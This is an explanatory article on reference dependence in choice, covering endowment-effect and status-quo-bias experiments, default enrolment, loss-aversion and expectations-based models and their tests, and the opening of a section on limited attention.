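# Reference dependence in choice: do endowments, defaults and past choices change what people value or what they notice?

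## What the experiments found, and two ways to explain it

Reference dependence is the tendency of people's choices to vary with their starting point, even when their options stay the same. The starting point, or reference point, is the option or state against which a person compares the others. Dean (2022), in *Reference Point Effects*, lecture notes for a graduate course in behavioural economics, lists three candidates for it: what a person currently has, what the person gets by doing nothing, and what the person expects. In the laboratory, the reference point is often an endowment, an item that the experimenter hands over before the choice. Elsewhere it is often a default, or status quo, the option a person gets by doing nothing.

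People tend to keep what they own, what someone has preselected for them and what they chose last time. Under the standard economic theory of choice, these things should matter little, because a person ranks the options and takes the best one available, whatever she owned beforehand. Researchers broadly agree that the pattern exists but disagree about its cause. One explanation is that the reference point changes how good the options seem, which is called the utility channel. Another is that it changes which options, or which features of them, a person takes into account, which is called the attention channel. Some models use both.

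The best-known example is the endowment effect, in which people value an item more, or keep it more often, when they own it. The economist Richard Thaler coined the name in 1980 and tied it to loss aversion, the assumption that a loss weighs more than an equal gain. It is safer to use the name only for the pattern, without assuming that explanation. In their review, *The Endowment Effect* (2013), Ericson and Fuster suggest that "reference effect" might be a better term, since ownership itself does not necessarily drive the behaviour.

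### Mugs for sale

Two prices measure how much ownership matters. Willingness to accept is the lowest price at which an owner would sell, and willingness to pay is the highest price at which a non-owner would buy. For a cheap item the two should be nearly equal, because receiving it barely changes a person's wealth. Surveys had long suggested that they differ. *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) cites a 1974 survey of duck hunters, who would pay $247 on average to prevent the loss of a habitat but would demand $1,044 to accept it. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, though, and the gap could come from haggling or from the strangeness of the question.

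Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, answered that objection by using real goods and real money. They put coffee mugs, which sold for $6 at the university bookstore, in front of every other student in a Cornell class of 44. The 22 owners could sell their mugs, and the other 22 students could buy one with their own money. On a form listing possible prices, each student marked whether he or she would trade at each price. The experimenters ran this market four times, each time announcing the price at which supply met demand. They then drew one of the four markets at random and carried out its trades, so any of them might count.

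If owning a mug did not change its value to the owner, about half the mugs should have changed hands, however much or little the class as a whole liked mugs. Dean calls the 22 students who like the mug most the mug lovers. Handing out the mugs at random gives about 11 to mug lovers and 11 to other students, who should then sell theirs to the 11 mug lovers without one.

Before trading mugs, the same students had traded tokens under almost the same rules. The experimenters redeemed each token for a fixed sum that differed from student to student, so nobody had a reason to grow attached to one. After the mugs, the students traded boxed pens.

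| Item | Trades expected in each market | Trades seen | Median buying price | Median selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 11 | 12, 11, 10 | same as selling price | same as buying price |
| Mugs | 11 | 4, 1, 2, 2 | $2.75, then $2.25 | $5.25 |
| Pens | 11 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | $0.75 | $1.75 to $2.50 |

Repetition did not close the gap: the mug owners' median price stayed at $5.25 through all four markets, while the buyers' fell from $2.75 to $2.25 after the first. The token markets show that the students understood the forms and that the trading procedure did not deter them, so whatever limited trade in mugs had to do with the mugs themselves.

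Kahneman and colleagues then tested two other explanations. Some readers of early drafts thought that students might have misstated their values to move the market price. In a further experiment, the price was drawn at random, so no answer could influence it. Six trades took place where 14.5 were expected, and the median values were $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers. To test whether buyers simply disliked parting with cash, the experimenters added a group of choosers, who started without a mug and picked, at each price, between a mug and that sum of money. Choosers and sellers faced the same decision, since both would go home with either a mug or the cash, but sellers already had the mug. Among 77 students, the median value was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers.

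That comparison is the most informative one in the paper. It removes any effect of wealth, and since choosers behave much like buyers, it shows that most of the gap comes from owners' reluctance to give the mug up. It does not explain why they are reluctant. The size of the gap is also disputed. Dean reports that Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler claimed in 2005 to make it disappear with practice rounds and proper incentives, and that other researchers who reexamined the same data still found a gap for lotteries but not for mugs.

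### A mug for a chocolate bar

Knetsch had used a simpler design, with no prices. He gave a coffee mug to each of 76 students at the University of Victoria and asked them to fill in a short questionnaire. When they had finished, he showed them a 400-gram bar of Swiss chocolate and said they could have one in exchange for the mug. Anyone who wanted to swap held up a piece of coloured paper marked "trade", and one of four experimenters made the exchange on the spot. A second class of 87 students started with the chocolate and could swap it for the mug. A third class of 55 started with nothing and chose between the two.

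In the class that chose freely, 56 percent took the mug. Of the students who began with a mug, 89 percent ended with one, compared with 10 percent of those who began with chocolate. If these two classes had the same tastes as the first, about 82 of their 163 students should have traded, but only about 17 did.

This large difference in behaviour could come from small differences in taste. Ericson and Fuster point out that if most students were close to indifferent between a mug and a chocolate bar, even a slight pull toward the item in hand would produce figures like Knetsch's. Price experiments measure the strength of the pull, but buying differs from selling in many ways, so a price gap can have several causes. Exchange and price experiments therefore offset each other's weaknesses fairly well.

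Knetsch also measured the size of the effect without asking anyone to buy with their own money. He gave 41 students two small chocolate bars each and asked for the fewest dollars they would accept for them. He gave 39 others two dollar bills each and asked for the fewest bars they would accept for the money. A random draw set the terms of any trade, and students first had to show on a practice question that they understood why it was in their interest to answer honestly. On average, the chocolate was worth about $1.83 to students who started with it and $0.90 to those who started with money.

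### Defaults and past choices

The pattern appears even when nobody holds an object. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, most of them first-year MBA students, a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. Each question had a neutral version and several status quo versions. In the neutral version of one question, the student has inherited money from a great uncle and must choose among four investments. In a status quo version, the uncle has left a portfolio, much of it already in one of the four, and the taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant. In the neutral version, 32 percent chose the tax-free bonds, compared with 47 percent when the bonds were the inherited investment and 21 percent when another investment was.

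Pooling all such questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a line to the shares. If NEUT is the share of people who choose an option under neutral wording, then

- as the status quo, the option gets about 0.17 + 0.83 × NEUT;
- as an alternative to some other status quo, it gets about 0.83 × NEUT.

Roughly speaking, one person in six keeps the status quo whatever it is, and the rest choose as they would have anyway. Under neutral wording, four equally popular options would each draw 25 percent. If one of them is the status quo, by their estimates it draws 38.5 percent and each of the others draws 20.5 percent. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. For example, an option that would draw 9 percent among four under neutral wording draws about 25 percent as the status quo.

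All of these status quos came from the wording of a question. To see whether people's own earlier choices have the same effect, Samuelson and Zeckhauser devised a two-stage method in which the first choice becomes the status quo for the second. Students played managers of a regional airline who had to lease aircraft for two successive years and could change the lease between years at no cost. Before each year they read a forecast, either good (strong demand, stable fares) or bad (weak demand, price wars).

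Some people prefer a large fleet whatever the forecast, so counting how many students repeated their first choice would prove little. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore reversed the order of the forecasts in half the conditions and compared people who faced the same forecast with different histories. In the clearest version, 87 percent leased a large fleet when a good forecast came first, but only 66 percent did when it followed a bad year in which many had leased a small fleet. When the bad forecast came first, 62 percent leased a large fleet, compared with 79 percent when it followed a good year. Past decisions affected present ones even though changing them cost nothing.

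The airline evidence is weaker than it looks from those numbers. Samuelson and Zeckhauser ran four versions of the task, and two showed no significant effect. In one of those two, the differences went in the opposite direction to the one predicted, which they attributed to an option with extra advertising that students liked in good and bad years alike. They designed the clearest version after seeing the mixed results of the others. The students also earned nothing for their answers. The questions with a status quo written into them have held up better. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of them in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 participants recruited online. It found strong support for the bias in a budget allocation, the inherited portfolio and a choice among college jobs, but no substantial effect in a question about the colour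 of a car.

Later experimenters refined the two-stage design. In a version Dean describes, people first choose among one "target" lottery and two "dummy" lotteries. They then either keep the lottery they picked or switch to one of several new ones. This lets the experimenter steer most people toward the same status quo while the choice still feels like their own.

Field data show the same pattern, with far more money at stake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared the health plan choices of long-standing Harvard employees with those of new employees, who had no existing plan to keep. Among people aged 42 to 51, 43 percent of those enrolled since before 1980 were in the old Blue Cross plan, compared with 23 percent of recent enrollees. Only about 3 percent of employees switched plans in an ordinary year.

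Enrolment in retirement plans became the standard field case. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a savings plan funded from wages, and employees traditionally had to sign up for it. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a firm that began enrolling new employees automatically unless they opted out. Participation among new employees rose by 48 percentage points. According to Dean, they were more likely to take part than some colleagues who had worked under the old rule for over twenty years. The new rule changed what happened to employees who did nothing, but left the economics of saving the same. Madrian and Shea attributed the behaviour partly to inertia and partly to employees reading the default as investment advice, so even this clean case may have more than one cause. Lawmakers have acted on such findings. According to *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent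 default contribution rate* (2023), American law requires most 401(k) plans set up after 2022 to enrol employees automatically from 2025.

### Writing a choice down

Separating the two channels requires some notation. A preference is a person's ranking of options from best to worst. Utility is a number assigned to each option, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options, so maximising utility means choosing the highest-ranked option available. A menu, *S*, is the set of available options. The reference point, *r*, is an option on the menu, and *c*(*S*, *r*) is the option a person chooses from *S* when starting from *r*.

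In standard theory, *c*(*S*, *r*) is the same option whatever *r* is. Knetsch's results contradict this. Let *S* contain a mug and a chocolate bar. If his classes were alike, the gap between 89 percent and 10 percent means that at least 79 percent of students would have kept whichever item he gave them, so that *c*(*S*, mug) was the mug and *c*(*S*, chocolate) was the chocolate.

A person whose choices depend on *r* can still satisfy menu consistency, which economists call WARP (the weak axiom of revealed preference). It requires that, with the reference point fixed, an option chosen from a large menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that contains both that option and the reference point. In symbols, if a menu *T* lies inside *S* and includes both *r* and *c*(*S*, *r*), then *c*(*T*, *r*) = *c*(*S*, *r*). Suppose a diner's reference point is pasta, her usual dish, and she picks the fish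 from a menu of pasta, fish and beef. If the kitchen runs out of beef, she should still pick the fish, because she has lost only an option she did not choose.

Knetsch's experiments don't test menu consistency, because he changed the reference point and kept the menu the same. People also choose differently from one occasion to the next, so some theorists replace the single choice *c*(*S*, *r*) with a probability for each option. Kovach and Suleymanov (2021) do this in *Reference Dependence and Random Attention*, but still describe a choice problem by a menu and a reference point.

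### Two people who keep the same fund

Suppose a saver's pension contributions go by default into fund *r*, and she could move them at no cost to fund *x* or fund *y*. If she judged the funds without a starting point, their utilities would be 6 for *r*, 8 for *x* and 4 for *y*.

Suppose first that she reads about all three funds carefully, but giving up *r* feels like a loss and takes 3 off the value of anything she switches to. Fund *x* is then worth 8 − 3 = 5 to her, and fund *y* is worth 4 − 3 = 1. Both are less than the 6 she gets from *r*, so she keeps it.

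Suppose another saver has the same tastes but feels no loss. She looks at her current fund, *r*, and then at *y* because it comes next on the list, but she stops before reaching *x*. Her consideration set, the part of the menu that she notices and compares, contains only *r* and *y*. She values *r* at 6 and *y* at 4, so she keeps *r*.

An observer with access to the fund's records sees *c*({*r*, *x*, *y*}, *r*) = *r* in both cases. Repeating Samuelson and Zeckhauser's comparison between a neutral menu and one with a status quo would not help either. Without a default, the first saver picks *x* because there is nothing to lose, and the second may well read the whole list and also pick *x*. Under either explanation, a default raises the share of people who choose *r*, and the classic experiments measure only that rise. According to *Random Attention and Unobserved Reference Alternatives* (2024),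 several of the main theoretical models assume that the status quo affects preferences, though it might also affect attention. The data on defaults gave theorists little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

Failure to notice the alternatives is a more plausible explanation in some settings than in others. In Knetsch's classroom there were only two items, and the experimenter showed everyone the one they did not own. If the students given chocolate had the same tastes as the class that chose freely, 56 percent of them preferred a mug, yet only 10 percent took one. If ownership worked only by hiding the other item, about four in five of those who wanted a mug must have overlooked one they had just been offered. That is hard to believe, although ownership might still have drawn their thoughts to the good features of the item they held. A new employee may have a dozen funds to compare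 and a form she need never open, and it is easy to believe that she never considered most of the funds.

To tell the two savers apart, an experiment has to change something other than the default. It could withdraw fund *y*, which neither saver wants, and keep *r* as the default. The saver who feels the loss still compares 6 with 5 and stays with *r*. The saver who missed *x* may now notice it, since it is the only alternative left, and switch. She would then have chosen *r* from three funds but *x* from two, which violates menu consistency even though the reference point is the same on both menus. The loss from leaving *r* cannot cause this reversal by itself, because it lowers the value of *x* by the same amount on either menu.

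The cause matters because it helps determine whether someone who keeps a default wants it. A saver who keeps *r* because giving it up would feel like a loss may be choosing what she wants, but one who never noticed *x* would switch if she read the whole list.

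## The view that reference points change utility

A saver who keeps her fund because leaving it would feel like a loss is loss-averse. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made loss aversion part of prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between gambles. In 1991 they extended it to choices without risk, such as choosing between a mug and a chocolate bar. Ericson and Fuster reviewed explanations of the endowment effect and concluded that loss aversion was still the leading one, although they thought the explanation might need several reference points at once.

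### Gains and losses on each dimension

In the 1991 model, a person splits each option into dimensions, such as mugs, chocolate and money. On each dimension she compares what the option would give her with what she has at the reference point. A gain counts at face value and a loss counts λ times over, where λ (lambda) is a number greater than 1 that measures her loss aversion. Let *u*ₖ(*x*) be the worth of what option *x* provides on dimension *k*. Seen from reference point *r*, the value of *x* is

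*V*(*x* | *r*) = Σₖ *g*(*u*ₖ(*x*) − *u*ₖ(*r*)),

where *g*(*z*) is *z* for a gain and λ*z* for a loss. Prospect theory has other parts, such as the assumption that each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, but the endowment effect does not depend on them.

Suppose a mug is worth 1 to a student, a chocolate bar is worth 1.2, and her λ is 2.

| She starts with | Value of ending with the mug | Value of ending with the chocolate | She takes |
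|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1.2 | the chocolate |
| the mug | 0 | 1.2 − (2 × 1) = −0.8 | the mug |
| the chocolate | 1 − (2 × 1.2) = −1.4 | 0 | the chocolate |

A student who prefers the chocolate when she has nothing to lose may still keep the mug if an experimenter hands her one. In general, an owner swaps only if the other item is worth more than λ times her own. With a λ of 2, a student keeps whichever item she receives unless the other is worth more than twice as much to her. That would account for Knetsch's results if few of his students had such a strong preference.

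In this view, the student feels a loss because she compares each dimension separately. If she added everything into a single total first, swapping a mug for something of equal worth would leave the total unchanged, and she would feel no loss. People should therefore swap more readily between similar items, which lie on the same dimension. Ericson and Fuster cite a 1998 study by Chapman that found this. The token markets of Kahneman and colleagues also fit, since a token that the experimenter redeems for cash lies on the same dimension as its price.

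*V* assigns each option a value that does not depend on the other options in the menu, so a person who maximises *V* from a fixed reference point always satisfies menu consistency, however large her λ.

### Prices and the size of λ

Loss aversion also produces a gap between buying and selling prices, and the size of the gap gives an estimate of λ. Suppose a mug is worth *v* dollars to someone. If she owns it and sells it at price *p*, she gains *p* and loses λ*v*, so her lowest selling price is λ*v*. Her highest buying price depends on whether paying feels like a loss. If it doesn't, she will pay up to *v*, and the ratio of selling to buying price is λ. If paying does feel like a loss, a price of *p* costs her λ*p*, so she will pay only up to *v*/λ, and the ratio is λ².

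In Kahneman and colleagues' first mug market, the median seller asked $5.25 and the median buyer offered $2.75, a ratio of about 1.9. The loss-aversion coefficient λ is then about 1.9 if buyers did not feel the payment as a loss, and about 1.4, the square root of 1.9, if they did.

The choosers in their later experiment help to decide between these figures. A chooser gains either a mug or money, so her price is *v*. The median seller's price was 2.3 times the median chooser's, while the median chooser's price was only 1.1 times the median buyer's. On this reading, the students were clearly loss-averse about mugs but barely loss-averse about the money they spent, which favours the estimate that leaves out loss aversion over money. Ericson and Fuster describe the wider evidence on loss aversion over money as mixed.

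A price gap cannot confirm the model by itself, because some λ will fit any ratio above 1. Experiments that change only the reference point give better evidence. Ericson and Fuster describe a 2012 field experiment in which Hossain and List promised factory workers the same bonus for the same output in two ways. Some workers would earn the bonus by reaching a threshold, while others received it provisionally and would forfeit it if they fell short. Productivity was higher among workers who could lose the bonus, although the result was more robust for teams than for individuals. In another 2012 experiment, by Fryer and colleagues, teachers who received a bonus in advance and had to return it if their students missed a target raised mathematics scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. An ordinary bonus paid afterwards had no detectable effect. Levitt and colleagues, however, found no difference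 between the two methods when they paid students.

These workers and teachers knew what they would earn in each case, so it is hard to argue that some of them overlooked an option. But having the money in hand may have kept the target on their minds.

Ownership could also raise an item's utility without any feeling of loss. According to the theory of motivated taste change, people think more highly of a thing because it is theirs, much as they tend to think well of themselves. Offers for a second mug can help separate this effect from loss aversion. Buying a mug is a gain whether or not the buyer already has one, so loss aversion gives owners no reason to pay more than non-owners. Morewedge and colleagues (2009) found that owners offered significantly more for a second mug than non-owners offered for a first. However, Strahilevitz and Loewenstein (1998) found no sign of changed tastes after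 a few minutes of ownership and only some after about an hour. Most classroom experiments last minutes, so taste change is unlikely to explain much of what they found.

### Expectations as the reference point

Tversky and Kahneman did not settle what the reference point is. They thought it was usually a person's current position, but that aspirations, expectations, norms and comparisons with other people could also shape it. Ericson and Fuster imagine an employee who receives a bonus of $9,800. She may be pleased because it is more than she expected and more than she got last year, but displeased because a colleague got more and it falls short of $10,000. Someone applying the theory could choose whichever comparison fits her behaviour. Heffetz and List (2011) point out in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?* that this freedom makes the theory almost impossible to refute.

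The choice of reference point can reverse the prediction. Suppose a student owns a mug but has come to think of a pen as hers. Giving up the mug doesn't feel like a loss, but failing to get the pen does, so she may trade the mug for the pen even if she likes it slightly less.

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a rule in 2006: the reference point is what a person recently expected to get. They also kept ordinary utility in the model, so that a mug is worth something for the coffee it holds as well as for being a gain. Total utility is

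*U* = Σₖ *u*ₖ(*x*) + Σₖ *μ*(*u*ₖ(*x*) − *u*ₖ(*r*)),

where *μ*(*z*) is η*z* for a gain and ηλ*z* for a loss. The number η (eta) sets how much gains and losses matter compared with the good itself. If a person's expectations were uncertain, she compares her outcome with each thing she might have got and weights each comparison by its probability. Someone who expected a mug with a 50 percent chance and receives one therefore feels half the gain of someone who expected nothing.

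In this model, a mug owner who expects to keep her mug swaps it for chocolate only if the chocolate is worth at least (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η) times as much as the mug. With η = 1 and λ = 3, that multiplier is 2, the same as in the 1991 model with a λ of 2. Estimates of λ from the two models are therefore not directly comparable. If η is 1, the price ratios that gave 1.9 and 1.4 above imply λs of about 2.8 and 1.8.

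What a person expects depends partly on what she plans to do, and her best choice depends partly on what she expects. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore required plans and expectations to be consistent. A plan is a personal equilibrium if someone who expects to carry it out will want to do so. Take the student who values the mug at 1 and the chocolate at 1.2, with η = 1 and λ = 3. She owns the mug and knows she will be able to swap it for the chocolate.

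- If she plans to keep the mug, keeping it gives her 1. Swapping would give her 1.2, plus a gain of 1.2, minus a loss of 3, or −0.6 in all. She keeps the mug.
- If she plans to swap, swapping gives her 1.2. Keeping the mug would give her 1, plus a gain of 1, minus a loss of 3.6, or −1.6 in all. She swaps.

Both plans are personal equilibria. Kőszegi and Rabin suggested that a person picks the one with the higher utility at the outset, which they called the preferred personal equilibrium. Here that is the plan to swap, so someone who is certain she can trade should show no endowment effect.

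The effect returns when she is unsure whether she will be able to trade. Suppose she will get the chance to swap with probability *p*, and plans to take it. She then partly expects the mug and partly the chocolate. If *p* is 10 percent, swapping when the chance comes gives her −0.42 and keeping the mug gives her 0.74, so she would abandon her plan. She would follow through on it only if *p* is above about 36 percent.

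This theory can explain why the endowment effect disappears in some laboratories. Ericson and Fuster note that Plott and Zeiler explained the trading rules at length before giving anyone a mug, so their subjects probably expected to be able to sell. The theory may also explain why List found, in 2003, that experienced dealers at sports card shows had no endowment effect for memorabilia, since dealers expect to resell what they acquire. But it does not explain why List later found that the most experienced traders showed no endowment effect for mugs and chocolate bars either, which they had no obvious plans to resell. Nor does it explain why the price gap persisted in the experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, whose subjects must have expected to trade by the second mug market.

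### Experiments that vary expectations

A direct test holds the goods fixed and changes only what people expect. In 2011, Ericson and Fuster gave students a mug and told them they might be able to exchange it for a pen, depending on the roll of a ten-sided die. Some had a 10 percent chance of being allowed to trade and others a 90 percent chance. After unrelated tasks that gave them time to get used to their odds, the students said whether they would trade if allowed. Of those with a 10 percent chance, 23 percent chose to trade, compared with 57 percent of those with a 90 percent chance.

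Kőszegi and Rabin's theory predicts this result, but the sample was small. Heffetz and List report that it had 45 subjects and that another version, with 63, produced the opposite pattern. In that version, 38 percent of those with a 10 percent chance kept the mug, compared with 71 percent of those with a 90 percent chance. The main difference was that subjects in the first version saw a coin decide their odds, while those in the second did not see how theirs had been set. Subjects in the second version may have taken the odds as a clue to the mug's value.

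Ericson and Fuster's second experiment measured prices. Students had either a 10 percent or an 80 percent chance of getting a mug for free and chose between the mug and various sums of money. Those with the higher chance valued the mug 20 percent more, or 30 percent more after adjustment for how much each student valued a pen. Under the theory, the price should be

*u* × (1 + *p* × η(λ − 1)/(1 + η)),

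where *u* is the mug's ordinary utility and *p* is the chance of getting it. With η = 1 and λ = 3, prices should be 64 percent higher at 80 percent than at 10 percent. The observed difference implies weaker loss aversion, with a multiplier for a sure owner of roughly 1.3 to 1.45 instead of 2. The students' expectations did not change how much they valued a second mug, so the first effect probably did not come from a change in taste.

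Heffetz and List asked whether expectations could produce an endowment effect without ownership. Each of their 102 subjects sat at a table with a mug and a pen and tossed a coin to determine which item they were assigned. In one group, subjects had a 99 percent chance of going home with the assigned item and a 1 percent chance of choosing freely. In the other, the odds were reversed. On a two-question quiz to check understanding, 94 subjects answered both questions correctly at the first attempt. The subjects then chose an item before learning whether their choice would count.

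If the theory is right and λ is 3, someone who is almost certain to get the assigned item should choose it unless the other is worth more than twice as much to her. The coin toss should then matter a great deal to people with a 99 percent chance of getting the assigned item and hardly at all to the others. In the experiment, 80 percent of subjects whose coin had assigned the mug chose it, compared with 67 percent of those whose coin had assigned the pen. But the difference was smaller among people with the 99 percent chance (8 percentage points) than among the others (17 points), the opposite of the prediction. A second experiment with 434 subjects added people who knew that the coin toss did not apply to them. It found only small differences, often in the wrong direction. One weakness of the design is that people with the 99 percent chance had little reason to think hard about their choice,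 because it counted only one time in a hundred.

Goette, Harms and Sprenger (2014), in *Randomizing Endowments*, argued that varying the chance of being allowed to trade is not a sharp test. A student who expects to keep her mug will end up with it whether or not she is allowed to trade, so under the theory that chance need not affect her choice. They therefore varied the chance of being forced to trade. At the University of Lausanne, 229 students received a mug to sell and 236 received 10 Swiss francs (about $10) to buy one. The students stated their prices as in the experiments of Kahneman and colleagues, but the trade had a 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent chance of going ahead whatever price they stated.

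When the chance of a forced trade is 50 percent, a seller who hopes to keep her mug and a buyer who hopes to keep his money both expect to end up with a mug half the time and money half the time. They therefore have the same reference point and should value the mug equally. Above 50 percent, buyers should value it more than sellers do, because buyers then have more reason to expect a mug. The last column below shows the theory's predicted gap when η and λ are set to match the prices in the first row.

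| Chance of forced trade | Sellers' average price (francs) | Buyers' average price (francs) | Gap | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.96 | 4.45 | 2.51 | 2.51 (fitted) |
| 25% | 7.06 | 3.65 | 3.41 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 6.40 | 3.73 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 75% | 7.07 | 4.08 | 2.99 | −1.24 |

The gap did not shrink. Goette and colleagues then ran two variations, which brought the total to 930 people. In the first, 228 law students read about forced trade before they saw the mug. Buyers' prices rose from 3.24 francs at a 25 percent chance of forced trade to 4.64 at 75 percent, and the gap fell to 0.77 francs. This was about half the change the theory implies. In the second, with 237 people in a laboratory, a random draw set the price, and a gap of 2.13 francs remained even when forced trade was 99 percent likely.

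Goette and colleagues suggested that people do not fully foresee how a change in their circumstances will change their feelings, an error economists call projection bias. A buyer may not imagine the loss he would feel if he expected to get the mug and then did not. This explanation would keep loss aversion but drop the assumption that people correctly predict their own gains and losses, which personal equilibrium requires.

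Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, tested whether expectations still matter once they have been disappointed. He gave each of 65 students a bag of ten marbles, of which either one or seven were blue, and a student who drew a blue marble won a water bottle. The winners then named a selling price and the others a buying price. The students did not know in advance that they would be asked for prices. If their earlier expectations still mattered, and λ is 3 and η is 1, losers who had had a 70 percent chance should have been willing to pay about 1.55 times as much as losers who had had a 10 percent chance. The 70 percent group offered $4.22 on average and the 10 percent group $4.12. Owning the bottle mattered much more, since sellers asked for about $3 more than buyers offered. With only 14 and 15 buyers in the two groups, the experiment could easily have missed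 a modest effect. The result might also mean that people adjust their reference point as soon as they learn that they have lost.

Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. Ericson and Fuster cite an experiment by Abeler and colleagues (2011) in which people who might receive a fixed payment regardless of effort worked harder when that payment was larger, as if to avoid earning less than it. Later versions of the task gave contradictory results. *An Endowment Effect for Risk* (Sprenger, 2010) found some support in how people respond when their starting point is a gamble. In experiments with mugs, pens and bottles, though, the studies with larger samples have mostly found that expectations have little effect, while possessing the item still has one.

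### When losses do not loom larger

All of these tests assumed that everyone is loss-averse. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) argue in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* that this assumption is wrong and could explain the conflicting results. Some people are gain-seeking, meaning they weigh gains more than losses (λ < 1), and for them the theory's predictions change sign.

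Take the price formula used for Ericson and Fuster's experiment, with η = 1. For people who weigh losses three times as heavily as gains (λ = 3), raising the chance of a free mug from 10 to 80 percent raises the price from 1.1 to 1.8 times the mug's ordinary utility. For people who weigh losses half as heavily as gains (λ = 0.5), the same change lowers the price from 0.975 to 0.8 times that utility. These effects partly cancel in an average over both groups, so a small experiment may find nothing.

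In two preregistered experiments, Campos-Mercade and colleagues measured each person's attitude to losses before varying expectations. The first, with 1,024 people, followed the design of the exchange experiments with goods. The second paid 500 people to transcribe lines of blurry Greek text. These subjects first said how many lines they would transcribe at each of 30 rates of pay. Some rates were certain, such as 20 cents a line, and others were uncertain with the same average, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. The researchers compared each person's answers at matching rates to see how she weighed gains against losses.

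The second stage varied what the same people could expect to earn. They had a 50 percent chance of being paid 20 cents a line and otherwise received a sum that did not depend on their work. In one condition that sum was probably $20, and in the other it was probably nothing. Since the return to each line was the same in both, people with standard preferences should do the same amount of work, as should people whose reference point is the status quo. A loss-averse person whose reference point is her expected earnings should work more when the $20 is likely, because earning little would then disappoint her. A gain-seeking person with the same reference point should work less.

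In both experiments, people were loss-averse on average, but about a quarter were gain-seeking. More loss-averse people responded more to expectations, as the theory predicts. Without separating people by their loss aversion, Campos-Mercade and colleagues would have found limited support for the theory or none. Gain-seeking people responded in the opposite direction on average in only one experiment. In the other, they responded in the same direction as everyone else, though less strongly, which the theory does not allow. Some of the evidence on exchange had appeared earlier in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points* (Goette, Graeber and colleagues, 2020). Lorenz Goette and Charles Sprenger worked on both this reply and the forced-exchange experiment that had rejected the theory.

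The reply convincingly explains why average effects are weak and differ from study to study, but it explains the forced-exchange results less well. At a 50 percent chance of forced trade, the formulas for the buying and selling prices both reduce to the mug's ordinary utility, whatever λ is, so mixing loss-averse and gain-seeking students should not leave a gap of 2.67 francs. Campos-Mercade and colleagues think that expectations are probably not the only influence, and suggest others, including the status quo and attention.

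The proportion of gain-seeking people also depends on who takes part. Campos-Mercade and colleagues report that Chapman and colleagues (2024) put the average share at 22 percent across seven earlier studies of gambles and one of the two experiments just described. In the general population, Chapman and colleagues found shares as high as 59 percent. The claim that losses weigh about twice as much as gains may therefore describe university students better than everyone else. Loss aversion cannot explain why savers with a λ below 1, who weigh losses less than gains, stay with an inferior default.

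### Which reference points people use

Another approach is to infer the reference point from people's choices. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, asked 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova to make 70 choices between pairs of gambles. Each person had a one-in-three chance of playing out one of her choices for real money, and those who did won, on average, more than half the average weekly salary. Baillon and colleagues then estimated which of six rules best described each person's reference point, allowing λ and other features of her preferences to vary.

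| Rule | The reference point is | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | what the person has before choosing | 30% |
| MaxMin | the most she can be sure of getting | 30% |
| Prospect itself | every outcome of the gamble she picks, weighted by its chance | 20% |
| MinMax | the smaller of the two gambles' best prizes | 10% |
| Expected value | the average payoff of the gamble she picks | 6% |
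| Likeliest outcome | the payoff with the highest probability | 1% |

Under the MaxMin rule, a person's reference point is the largest amount she can guarantee herself. For example, one gamble might pay 100 or nothing with equal chances, and another might pay 75 with a 25 percent chance and 25 otherwise. The first could pay nothing, while the second always pays at least 25, so her reference point is 25. She treats 75 and 100 as gains and 0 as a loss.

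The rule closest to Kőszegi and Rabin's theory takes the prospect itself as the reference point, as in the version of the theory in which expectations adjust to the choice. Kőszegi and Rabin do not assume that people misjudge probabilities, and when Baillon and colleagues removed that assumption from the models based on expectations, the share of people this rule described fell from 20 to 10 percent. They could not test the preferred personal equilibrium, because its reference point depends on the choice it is supposed to explain. The status quo and MaxMin rules together accounted for 60 to 75 percent of people in every version they considered reliable.

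λ was 2.34 for the group as a whole, but it varied with the reference point. The median was 2.24 among people who used MaxMin and 0.50 among those who used MinMax, who weighed gains twice as heavily as losses. Fitting a single λ to everyone without accounting for their reference points would average over quite different ways of choosing.

Baillon and colleagues studied choices between sums of money with known odds, and they warn that the results may not carry over to consumer goods. A saver choosing among pension funds has a default and perhaps a history with one of the funds, and their experiment included neither. The status quo seems the natural candidate for her reference point, but possession, expectations and earlier choices may each affect it too.

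Ericson and Fuster's suggestion that people have several reference points would fit this. On this view, a person compares an option with what she owns, what she expects and perhaps what she used to have, and each comparison adds its own gains and losses with its own weight η. Ownership could then sustain a price gap in the forced-exchange experiment even if expectations did little, while expectations could still matter when people think about them. Several reference points would also fit a 2009 experiment by Knetsch and Wong, in which people kept an item they were holding even though the experimenters had told them they did not yet own it.

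The drawback is that the model regains the flexibility Kőszegi and Rabin had tried to remove. With a separate weight for each reference point, it can fit most of the results above, but an experimenter needs to measure those weights in one setting before using them to predict behaviour in another.

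## The view that reference points change which options are considered

The saver who overlooked fund *x* had ordinary, fixed tastes but still kept a fund she ranked below it. In theories of limited attention, a person's ranking of the options does not change with her reference point. She chooses the highest-ranked option among those she considers (her consideration set), which may not include the best one on the menu.

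If a person may have missed an available option *x*, an observer can infer nothing from her choice of *y* about how she ranks the two. In standard theory, by contrast, someone who picks *y* when *x* is available likes *y* at least as much as *x*.

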